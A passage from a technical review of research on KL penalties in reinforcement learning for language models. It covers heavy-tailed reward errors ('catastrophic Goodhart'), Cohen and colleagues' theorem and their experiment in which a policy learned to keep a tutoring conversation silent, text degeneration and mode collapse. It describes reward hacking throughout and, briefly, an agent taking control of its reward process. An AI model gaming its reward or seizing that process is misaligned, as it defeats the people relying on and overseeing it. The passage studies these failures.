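They then extend the result to language models, assuming that each token the policy chooses leads to exactly one next state and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions hold when a reward model scores a single response, but not in a conversation with an unpredictable user. The policy they construct multiplies the probability of every response above the threshold by one factor and that of every other response by another, so it meets the event bound exactly.

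Finally, suppose the true utility is light-tailed and only the error is heavy-tailed. As the KL divergence of these policies shrinks to zero, their expected reward can rise without limit while their expected utility returns to that of the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, which is that the policy is on average no better than the reference model. 99.9% of its responses may have the same distribution as the reference model's. The theorem doesn't describe the other 0.1%, which could be gibberish, flattery or anything else that the reward wildly overrates, and which would amount to a thousand answers a day in a system that answers a million questions.

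The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Training would have trouble finding the one in the example, because a billion samples from the reference model would have about a one in a billion chance of including a reward above one million. The policy would have to reach such rewards through intermediate responses, each making the next more likely. Developers would probably notice the problem in the reward log, even if the KL log looked normal. With 256 responses per batch, about 23% of batches would contain at least one of the extreme responses, and the average reward in those batches would jump from about 1.5 to more than 3,900.

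Kwa and colleagues doubt that training with a fixed β would end at a tiny KL divergence. They think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow without limit, in which case utility might grow too. They worry more about a fixed KL limit, or a controller like Ziegler and colleagues' that adjusts β to hit a KL target. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward's errors, and how extreme those exploits are. More extreme exploits need more KL divergence, which the policy can free up by lowering quality or by exploiting less often. Once exploits provide most of the reward, lowering the quality of ordinary responses reduces the reward very little. The argument is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a policy.

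### What light tails guarantee

If the reference model's rewards are light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence also limits how much the expected reward can rise, and this maximum gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of K nats can raise the average by at most √(2K), which is 0.26 for the 0.034 nats in the example above and 4.5 for 10 nats.

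Kwa and colleagues also give conditions under which optimisation keeps helping. If the error and the utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. The last step of their printed proof seems to assume the conclusion, but the formula for the optimal policy gives a direct argument. That policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(X/β) × exp(V/β). Since X and V are independent, the first factor has no effect on the distribution of V, and the policy selects for utility just as if the reward had no error. (The optimum exists for every β only if the tails fall faster than every exponential, as those of a normal distribution do.)

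Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice. They suggest this explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models look light-tailed.

One of their footnotes gives an example. Let quality be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For responses within one standard deviation of average quality, the reward has a normally distributed error with a variance of 4, and for all other responses it has no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Even so, nearly all of the very highest scores go to middling responses with large positive errors, because an excellent response's score equals its quality. According to the footnote, the average quality of the top-scoring responses approaches 0. The limit should be 1, since the best of the middling responses need the smallest errors to reach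 a given score, but in either case stricter selection eventually stops improving quality. A light-tailed reward therefore rules out enormous gains at tiny KL divergences, but it doesn't rule out overoptimisation.

Heavy tails are a problem for other methods too. Kwa and colleagues consider outputting only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold, again with error and utility independent. If the error's tail is heavy enough and much heavier than the utility's, raising the threshold eventually returns average utility to its level with no threshold, because an extremely high reward then almost always comes from an extreme error.

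### Measuring the tails of reward models

Whether this matters in practice depends on how real reward models score text. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. Starling's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the small model's scores were approximately normal on 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores on random strings were harder to interpret, because their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's and included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama texts, because nobody uses a random string generator as a reference model.

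One can learn little from 16,000 samples about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the example above depends on events with a probability of 10^−18. Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran an adversarial search, which replaced tokens one at a time to raise Starling's score. The best string it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for Llama's own text. The string's log-probability under Llama was about −1,340 nats. The search used strings of 133 tokens, so this is about 10 nats per token, roughly what one would expect of tokens drawn at random from Llama's vocabulary.

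A policy that wrote this string in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 points of reward. A policy with the same KL divergence that produced only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses would gain much more. So this string is a poor target for a KL-penalised policy. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a better search might find better strings.

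Later measurements on ordinary text agree with those of Kwa and colleagues. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports 5,000 scores from a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The upper tails were close to those of a truncated normal distribution. However, *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a parametric model of the tail or test whether its estimated shape was stable. Heavy tails haven't been found in the cases examined, but reward models may still have them.

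Many rewards can't have heavy tails. If a checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, changing 0.1% of responses can raise the average reward by at most 0.001. The argument applies more naturally to rewards that depend on outcomes in the world. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks for profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and capping the reward would leave the agent with no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

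### Training on heavy-tailed rewards

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO against a small reward model, and raised the absolute value of each score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The transformation never changes which of two responses scores higher. If the original scores are normally distributed, any power above 2 makes them heavy-tailed.

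A larger reward model that was not used in training scored the results. With a KL penalty and heavy-tailed rewards, its scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model, while the reward used in training generally kept rising. Adding heavy-tailed noise instead of transforming the scores gave the same pattern. The collapse did not occur with penalties that weight large probability ratios more heavily than KL does.

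These runs show that outliers in the reward can make a KL penalty less effective. They aren't a direct test of the theorem, because quality fell as the KL divergence grew, and the theorem concerns policies with almost no KL divergence. GRPO also limits the effect of outliers. In its usual form it divides the rewards in a group by their standard deviation, so in a group of eight no response can be more than about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, however high its raw reward.

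In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the heavy tails arise on their own. They fed the policy's token numbers directly into a reward model with a different vocabulary, without converting them to text, so the reward model scored something other than what the policy had written. An earlier attack of this kind had found nonsensical outputs with abnormally high scores. Under the KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the scores from a separate reward model again rose and then fell. Ordinary training runs don't skip the conversion to text, but the experiment suggests that measuring tails before training isn't enough, because training may exploit weaknesses in the reward model and produce extreme scores that never appeared in ordinary samples.

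### Close to an imitator, far from people

Cohen and colleagues begin by noting that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so a policy can stay close to a model that imitates people and still be arbitrarily far from how people behave. Their argument doesn't depend on enormous rewards.

Training makes such gaps likely because pre-training and the KL penalty use divergences that run in opposite directions. Pre-training minimises KL(people || reference), which hardly rises if the reference model gives a total probability of 0.5% to things nobody would write. The KL penalty then limits KL(policy || reference), an average over what the policy writes. If the whole 0.5% falls on one of these things, the divergence of a policy that does it in every response can be as low as about 5.3 nats. Neither quantity limits KL(policy || people), which matters if the aim is human-like behaviour.

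In a situation unlike any in its training data, a cautious imitator has too little evidence to predict what people would do, so it must spread its probability over many actions, including some that people would never take. Reinforcement learning can then raise the probability of those actions if they earn more reward.

### The theorem about new situations

Cohen and colleagues make this precise for Solomonoff induction, an idealised imitator that no real computer can run in full. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how people choose their actions. A program that is L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The imitator increases the weights of programs that predicted people's past actions well, and predicts the next action with a weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

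The theorem shows that once an event happens for the first time in the agent's history, there is a policy that achieves almost the highest possible reward from then on. This policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. Δ is a constant plus the combined length of short programs that describe the reward, the event, and a number that combines the targeted reward with the imitator's probability for the history so far. The limit covers the rest of the agent's life, however long that is.

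The proof works by modifying the imitator's own hypotheses:

1. Take any program in the mixture and write a second version of it. The second version makes the same predictions until the new event happens, and afterwards predicts that the person will follow a policy that nearly maximises the reward.
2. The second version needs at most Δ extra bits, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original.
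3. Until the event happens, both versions make identical predictions. Past data therefore can't favour one over the other, and the ratio of their weights stays the same however much data there is.
4. When the event happens, the second versions together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator must then give any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-maximising policy gives it.
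5. The log-ratio of that policy is therefore never above Δ bits, and neither is its average, the KL divergence.

If Δ were 30 bits, the KL divergence would be at most 20.8 nats. The proof holds even if the people who supplied the data would never behave like this policy, because it doesn't use the data from before the event to determine what happens after it.

Collecting more data rules out simple new events only extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as time passes, the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the arrival of time step one billion is new when it happens and takes very few words to describe. A policy can also copy the imitator until such an event occurs, which keeps its KL divergence at zero and leaves its whole KL budget available.

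The theorem shows that the KL limit permits a policy with near-maximal reward, which is a safety problem only if such a policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue that it often would be. An agent acting in the world might get the most reward by taking control of the process that provides it, and an agent rewarded for an imperfect measure may do badly on everything the measure leaves out.

The size of Δ also matters. They consider it small because it covers only the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But even a 100-byte program has 800 bits, or about 555 nats, which is much more than the budgets of 10 and 20 nats in their own experiment. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a single short response with a tight budget. It is more relevant to agents that run for a long time under a per-token limit, because the total allowance grows with every token while the bound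 stays fixed. At 0.02 nats per token, an agent would accumulate 555 nats in about 28,000 tokens.

### A teacher who says nothing

Real language models are not Solomonoff inductors, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether something similar happens in practice. They used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning could change the probabilities of the teacher's tokens. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

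The designers presumably wanted an encouraging teacher. But an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and the total reward depended on how many replies fitted into the episode. If three empty exchanges fit in the space of one warm exchange, they earn 1.5, while the warm one earns at most 1.

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token and couldn't get it to work. A small coefficient made the penalty negligible once the policy had found a high-reward strategy, but when the coefficient was large enough to prevent that, the policy never learned anything. They then built a KL limit into the policy. At each token, the network's output set how much of the remaining KL budget to use, and the software mixed the network's proposed distribution with Mixtral's to use that amount. The total budget rose gradually during training to either 10 or 20 nats per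 episode.

With a budget of 20 nats, the policy used much of it near the beginning to establish a pattern in which teacher and student both said nothing. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. Continuing the pattern then added very little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the budget was too small to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but the policy still used almost all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

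GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The first figure in each cell is how often it chose the policy named first in the column heading.

| Question | 20 nats v. Mixtral | 10 nats v. Mixtral | 20 nats v. 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which teacher is better? | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 17.7% v. 82.3% |
| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 4.0% v. 96.0% | 29.0% v. 71.0% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

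Cohen and colleagues also retrained the policies on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average KL divergence per token. Empty replies did not become rarer, as they should have if the per-token average determined how strange the teacher's behaviour was. They were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20 nats, and more of each conversation came after the switch to silence.

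The experiment covers only seven training runs, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its policy hadn't learned to earn nearly as much reward as the others. Discarding it makes sense if the question is what a well-optimised policy does within the KL budget, but the remaining runs then overstate how reliably training produces silence. The reported margins of error, about 2 to 5 percentage points, are consistent with roughly 300 pairs of transcripts per comparison and don't account for differences between training runs.

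The judge was a language model, which is less of a problem than usual because an empty message is easy to recognise. The trainable part of the policy was a single layer on top of Mixtral, so it had far fewer ways to change than a fully fine-tuned model. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm one step of their theoretical argument, that policies with near-maximal reward are simple *because* they maximise reward, since silence is simple for other reasons.

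Cohen and colleagues also roughly compare the policy with real conversations. A policy within 10 nats of those could establish persistent silence only if that behaviour already had a fair chance of occurring in them. They doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the policy was probably more than 10 nats from the process that produced the data, although it was within 10 nats of Mixtral. This is a guess, since nobody counted such conversations. Scraped web pages can contain blank fields and broken transcripts, so silence may be more common in the data than in classrooms.

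### A one-time cost

Staying silent kept the KL divergence small because a language model continues patterns. Suppose Mixtral would leave the teacher's first message empty once in a thousand times. After one empty message, the probability of another might be 0.1, then 0.5, then 0.9, and 0.99 from then on. A policy that always stays silent adds 6.9 nats with its first message, 2.3 with the second, 0.7 with the third, 0.1 with the fourth and 0.01 with each later one. Thirty empty messages come to about 10.3 nats, and the next thirty add only 0.3. These probabilities are invented, but Cohen and colleagues also observed that a large share of the total KL divergence came from the first few messages.

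The theorem's policy has the same structure. The Δ bits are the cost of switching to reward maximisation, and the limit doesn't rise afterwards.

Work on refusals gives independent evidence that early tokens can determine the rest of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that the KL divergence between models with and without safety training is largely concentrated in the first few tokens. Making a model without safety training begin its response with a refusal brought its safety close to that of a trained one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. Once the response starts as a refusal, the original model would also continue refusing, so safety training has little left to change at later positions.

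A refusal is an ordinary response to a dangerous request, but its KL divergence can have the same shape over the response as the silent teacher's. Someone who sees only the KL values therefore can't tell a sensible change from a bizarre one.

A switch to new behaviour adds little KL divergence only if the reference model would continue that behaviour by itself. Other changes can keep the divergence high throughout the response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which describes a method for training models to reason about safety, reports this pattern on safety data, while the divergence remains low on general data.

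### Total and per-token limits

The choice between a total KL limit and a per-token limit matters for safety because a switch to strange behaviour can add most of its divergence at once. Suppose the switch adds 20 nats and the behaviour adds almost nothing afterwards. A total limit of 10 nats rules out a policy that always makes the switch, however long the episodes are. A limit of 0.02 nats per token allows such a policy once episodes reach about 1,000 tokens.

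A penalty with a fixed β also becomes a weaker deterrent as episodes get longer, even if it counts the total KL divergence. At β = 0.1, the 20-nat switch reduces the objective by 2 points, once. If the strange behaviour then adds an extra 0.1 points of reward per message, it offsets the penalty after 20 messages, and every later message is a net gain.

For this reason, Cohen and colleagues define their limit over the agent's whole lifetime. Their experiment is also the best available evidence that the total matters more than the average, since doubling the length while halving the per-token average did not make the teacher's behaviour any less strange. However, the comparison covers only one task and two budgets. A tight total limit can also restrict long, useful answers, which need more room than short ones for harmless changes in wording. A looser limit would allow those changes, but a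 policy could use the extra room for a switch instead.

### Replies

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter compared the result with adversarial examples in image recognition, where a tiny change to a picture can make a classifier give a completely different answer. The attacker maximises some function while staying close to a real image, much as training maximises a faulty reward while staying close to a language model. The comparison fits the silent teacher fairly well, though any reader could easily see the change in that case, which was small only when measured in nats.

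The same commenter suggested checking text at several scales, such as the individual tokens and a short summary of the whole conversation. An empty message is unsurprising after several others, but "the teacher ignored the student for the entire lesson" is a strange summary. The commenter said that a KL penalty measured against real people would in principle catch this automatically, but nobody has such a reference. A language model might not give the strange summary a low probability, and the commenter said that someone would need to test this.

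Another objection was that an agent limited to behaviour people recognise can't do anything they couldn't do themselves. A person might gladly reward a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps towards it. Others replied that past behaviour isn't obviously a worse guide to new situations than past rewards. The objection is reasonable for scientific or strategic work, where an unfamiliar step may be the valuable part. It is weaker for tutoring, because students would hardly benefit from a tutor who used silence in unfamiliar ways.

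## Is likely text natural text?

A KL penalty can keep text natural only if the reference model gives natural text a higher probability than unnatural text. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) assume this in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* when they describe KL divergence from the original model as a measure of "naturalness". The assumption often holds, since gibberish is improbable under any decent language model. It failed for the silent teacher because Mixtral gave further silence a high probability once the conversation had gone quiet. Research on text generation had found similar failures years earlier.

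### Likelihood and variety

KL divergence is the difference between two averages over the policy's responses:

KL(policy || reference) = cross-entropy − entropy

cross-entropy = −Σ policy(y) × log reference(y)

entropy = −Σ policy(y) × log policy(y)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the identity as a lemma. The cross-entropy is low when the policy writes text that is probable under the reference model. The entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses.

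In the three-token example, the cross-entropy is 0.887 nats and the policy's entropy is 0.802, so the KL divergence is 0.085. The reference model's own samples have an average negative log-probability of 1.030 nats, so the policy's tokens are, on average, more probable under the reference model than its own samples are. The KL divergence is still positive because entropy has fallen even more, from 1.030 nats for the reference model to 0.802 for the policy.

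A KL penalty therefore rewards likely text and variety at the same rate, β per nat. Rewarding only likelihood would make the best policy always write the single most probable response, while rewarding only variety would produce gibberish, as Ziegler and colleagues' entropy bonus did. The sum of the two rewards is highest when the policy matches the reference model exactly.

If the reward pushes the policy to always give one response, the policy's entropy falls to zero, and the KL divergence is the negative log-probability of that response under the reference model. Among such policies, the penalty is lowest for the one whose response the reference model rates most likely, whether or not that response reads well.

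### An error in each direction

Suppose a policy has started a loop, and the reference model gives each next token of the loop a probability of 99%. If the policy always continues the loop, each token adds −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, to the KL divergence. Five hundred tokens of repetition add about 5 nats, which reduces the reward by half a point at β = 0.1. Entering the loop also adds to the divergence, but only once. The reference model itself would continue such a loop for 500 tokens about once in 150 attempts.

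The reference model might give an ordinary opening sentence, such as a polite acknowledgement of the question, a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the policy opens every response with that sentence, the KL divergence is at least 9.2 nats, nearly twice the figure for the loop. Yet a reader would reject the loop at once and notice nothing wrong with the opening.

A person who begins every reply with the same sentence is a little odd, and one could defend the higher figure on that basis, but a company may want this from a customer-service assistant. The figure is 9.2 nats because the policy uses the sentence every time. A policy that used it in one response out of ten would have to diverge by only 0.6 nats.

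### What readers think of likely text

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared human writing with text generated from GPT-2 Large using several decoding methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once and looks for a continuation that is probable as a whole. Pure sampling draws each token with the probability GPT-2 gives it. Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%.

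Each method is itself a policy, so it has a KL divergence from GPT-2. Greedy decoding and beam search always give the same text for a given prompt, so their divergence is the negative log-probability of that text under GPT-2. Nucleus sampling removes at most 5% of the probability at each token and rescales the rest, so its divergence is at most log(1/0.95), or about 0.05 nats per token. Holtzman and colleagues report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and the table converts it to nats. They counted a passage as a loop if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

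| Text | Negative log-probability per token | Passages ending in a loop | KL divergence from GPT-2 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 2.52 | 0.28% | unknown |
| Greedy decoding | 0.41 | 73.66% | 0.41 |
| Beam search | 0.39 | 28.94% | 0.39 |
| Nucleus sampling | 2.57 | 0.36% | at most 0.05 |
| Pure sampling | 3.12 | 0.22% | 0 |

The most likely text is not the most natural. Nearly three-quarters of the passages generated by greedy decoding ended in loops, and human writing was much less probable than either greedy or beam-search text. Holtzman and colleagues also found that a repeated phrase becomes more probable with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones.

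KL divergence handles greedy decoding better than likelihood does. At 0.41 nats per token, a 200-token greedy passage is about 81 nats from GPT-2, so a tight KL budget would rule out greedy decoding. But KL divergence fails for pure sampling, which has a divergence of zero even though Holtzman and colleagues describe its text as incoherent. In one sample, talking cattle say, "Lunch, marge." Holtzman and colleagues attribute the incoherence to tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together receive too much probability.

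Nucleus sampling cuts off the least likely tokens. On a combined score for quality and variety that used human ratings, it scored 0.97, compared with 0.67 for pure sampling. So a policy up to 10 nats from GPT-2 over 200 tokens wrote better text than GPT-2 itself, and a KL penalty would have pulled it back toward GPT-2. GPT-2 is a very weak model by today's standards, and a stronger reference model should assign less probability to such tokens.

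*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) measured the relationship more directly by asking 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations covering a wide range of probabilities under GPT-2. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. For a prompt about an American football team, a nonsense continuation had a log-probability at the low end of the range, a sensible one had −74, and one that mostly repeated the prompt had −14. A policy that always wrote the repetition would have a KL divergence of 14 nats from GPT-2, compared with 74 for one that always wrote the sensible text.

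The turning point can't be very exact because it is based on 100 sentences, averaged in groups of five. Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's samples were beyond it, so a policy that stays very close to the reference model will rarely write such text. Training that favours such text could still make it common. If the share were 0.5%, a KL divergence of 5.3 nats would be enough for every response to come from beyond the turning point.

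Zhang and colleagues also tried selecting whole continuations by likelihood, after discarding everything past the turning point. This did worse than ordinary token-by-token methods. Likelihood can therefore roughly filter out nonsense, but it is a bad way to choose among the texts that remain.

### Why the likeliest text is bad

Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that the cause is in language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious and so good writing keeps moving to less predictable, more informative words. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, instead blame the training objective. They argue that models trained to predict text give repeats and frequent words more probability than human writing does. Their alternative training made text less repetitive and less dull without raising perplexity.

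If Welleck and colleagues are right, a better reference model would make the penalty better at preventing loops. Holtzman and colleagues' explanation implies that even a perfect model of human writing would give its highest probabilities to dull text. That would matter much more for a policy that the reward had already narrowed to a few responses than for one with near-zero KL divergence from that model, which would mix predictable and unpredictable text as people do.

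*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) proposes that text seems human-like when its information content, or negative log-probability, is close to the average for natural language. This favours the KL penalty over a plain reward for likelihood, because a policy that matches the reference model also matches its average information content. However, low-quality text can match the human average too. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) uses a sampling method designed to produce such text with the same perplexity as human text.

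GPT-2 had no training on human preferences. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, studied models that had such training, and found a trade-off in collections of text sampled from them. Collections with a higher average reward had a lower average log-likelihood under the model from before that training. The closed-form optimum suggests why, since it can be rearranged as

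log reference(y) + r(y)/β = log optimum(y) + log Z

For a given prompt, Z is constant, and the average of log optimum(y) varies little between large samples from the optimal policy, so a sample with a higher average reward must have a lower average log-likelihood under the reference model. At β = 0.1, one extra point of average reward corresponds to an average log-likelihood 10 nats lower. Readers will often prefer the less likely answers, but they won't necessarily find the likelier ones unnatural, because reward covers much more than naturalness.

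### The choice of reference model

These studies compare quality with likelihood. Plotting human ratings of fluency against measured KL divergence would test the penalty more directly. Ramamurthy and colleagues came closer to this with RL4LMs, their software library for training language models by reinforcement learning. They asked three people to rate the fluency of each sampled text in five tasks, partly to study the KL penalty. But in their main comparison with and without the penalty, they measured naturalness by perplexity.

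In that comparison, a small GPT-2 model continued film reviews, and a classifier rewarded positive sentiment.

| Training | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Supervised, on example texts | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO with the KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| PPO without the KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| PPO with the KL penalty, no discounting | 0.651 | 41.0 |

Without the penalty, the sentiment score and perplexity both rose much further, which Ramamurthy and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. The evidence is partly circular, because perplexity was also computed with GPT-2, and the penalty directly rewards text that is probable under GPT-2. Another reason for caution is that supervised training on human-written reviews raised perplexity more than penalised reinforcement learning did, which is not good evidence that such training makes text unnatural.

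In the usual runs, a token's credit for the final score shrank by 5% for every token between it and the end of the text. For the last row, Ramamurthy and colleagues removed this discount but kept the penalty, and perplexity rose almost as much as it had without the penalty.

Two other tasks went wrong in the opposite way. In one, the policy had to write a sentence using given concepts, and in the other it had to describe highlighted cells in a table. The original model, a 220-million-parameter version of T5, was very bad at both. Ramamurthy and colleagues report that the KL penalty then pushed the policy "towards nonsense", and the policy learned to repeat parts of its input.

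A weak reference model can have this effect because the penalty preserves the model's flaws along with its grammar. Suppose the reference copies the input 99% of the time and writes a proper sentence 1% of the time. A policy that always writes a proper sentence has a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats from the reference, while one that always copies can have as little as 0.01.

Using a reference model that had already trained on examples reduced the problem. As in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries, this also changed the policy's starting weights, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new reference. Either way, developers should read samples from the reference model before relying on a penalty to keep a policy close to it.

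### Natural responses without variety

A policy can write good text every time and still give nearly the same answer to everyone. Whether the KL penalty helps with this is disputed. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as common practice to add a KL term to keep some of the model's original diversity. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, attribute the loss of diversity to the KL term.

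Slocum and colleagues start their argument from disagreement among raters. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, and the reference model finds both equally likely. A standard reward model scores the first answer log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, higher. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds by exp(13.9), so it gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Yet its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.69 nats. The policy would keep the raters' 80/20 split only at β = 1, but Slocum and colleagues put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1.

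Small preferences grow in the same way. If 55% of people prefer one of two synonyms, the optimal policy uses it 88% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost always at β = 0.01, though each sentence remains natural. Slocum and colleagues connect this amplification with evidence that words common in ChatGPT's output became far more frequent in academic papers.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make the argument more general. For any two responses A and B, the closed-form optimum gives

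log( optimum(A) / optimum(B) ) = log( reference(A) / reference(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The reference model gives A 30% of the time, B 2% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 68% of the time. The table shows A's share of the correct answers under the optimal policy.

| Rewards | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equal | 94% | 94% | 94% |
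| A higher by 0.1 | 98% | 99.9997% | practically 100% |
| B higher by 0.1 | 85% | 0.07% | practically 0% |

When the rewards differ, β determines which answer is more common. If B's reward is higher by 0.1, the two answers are equally common at β = 0.037, with A more common above that value and B below it. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call commonly used, the same reward difference multiplies the odds of B over A by e^100, or about 10^43.

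When A and B earn equal rewards, changing β doesn't change the ratio of A to B. *SAGE* (2026) describes this kind of training as suppressing rare correct reasoning. At the optimum, though, B becomes more common, rising from 2% to about 6% at β = 0.1 if wrong answers earn one point less. A grows by the same factor, so B remains just as rare relative to A.

The optimum therefore collapses onto one answer when the differences in reward are large compared with β, or when the rewards are equal and the reference model already strongly favours one answer. The published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), likewise limits the claim to common settings such as a low β and equal rewards. Its title overstates the result, because two answers with equal rewards and equal reference probabilities remain equally likely at any β.

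*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, which seems to contradict the previous result. The proof shows that the optimal policy gives every response a nonzero probability, provided the reference model does. Both results are correct, but a response with a probability of 10^−43 will never appear, so the second guarantee has no practical value for variety.

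### Collapse in practice

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted. At several values of β up to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the reference model had favoured.

That is more collapse than the formula for equal rewards predicts, since the optimal policy would have kept the reference model's ratio. A likely explanation is that chance differences between batches pushed the policy towards one answer and the penalty was too weak to reverse the shift. If the reference model had been evenly split between the two answers, dropping one would have reduced the objective by only 0.02 points at β = 0.03.

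They then raised the reward of the less likely correct answer by just enough to cancel the reference model's preference, and many runs produced nearly equal numbers of 1s and 2s. The problem was much milder in a more realistic test, in which Qwen3-1.7B learned from a reward model and then answered creative questions. The model gave an average of 4.01 distinct answers before training and 3.96 or 3.88 after training with two ordinary algorithms. Both differences were well within the margin of error. The wording became more varied, but the range of meanings narrowed somewhat.

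### Whether the penalty is to blame

An older explanation, which *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) calls plausible, is that the direction of the KL divergence causes collapse. But the other direction, KL(reference || policy), has much the same problem when β is small. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a limit on the combined probability of all strategies except the best one. The limit is β times their combined probability under the reference model, divided by the smallest gap in reward. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the reward gap is 0.1 and β = 0.001, the worse answer appears at most 0.5% of the time, though still far more often than under the usual penalty.

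*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and says the KL term "merely opposes this pressure". This seems the better account, because the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe is worst with no penalty. Slocum and colleagues' complaint is still fair in a narrower sense, because the usual penalty can't reward more variety without pulling harder towards the text that is most probable under the reference model.

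Raising β can also make the model worse at its task. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that using β = 0.04 when training on mathematics delayed a collapse but substantially lowered accuracy.

Slocum and colleagues instead give the two terms of the KL divergence separate weights, α for the entropy and β for the cross-entropy. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The model often named the doctor Amelia. Sampling less predictable tokens at each step made the stories more varied, but also produced fragments of code and made-up words. Doubling α relative to β increased variety by a similar amount and damaged the text much less.

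The extra variety still weakens the protection against gibberish. If α is twice β, the optimal policy depends on the square root of the reference probability, so if two responses have equal rewards and one is 20 nats less probable under the reference model, it is only 10 nats less probable under the policy. Slocum and colleagues found that quality began to fall when they raised α too far. They got the best results with a setting between the usual penalty and the one that would reproduce the raters' proportions.

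## Training for reasoning with and without the penalty

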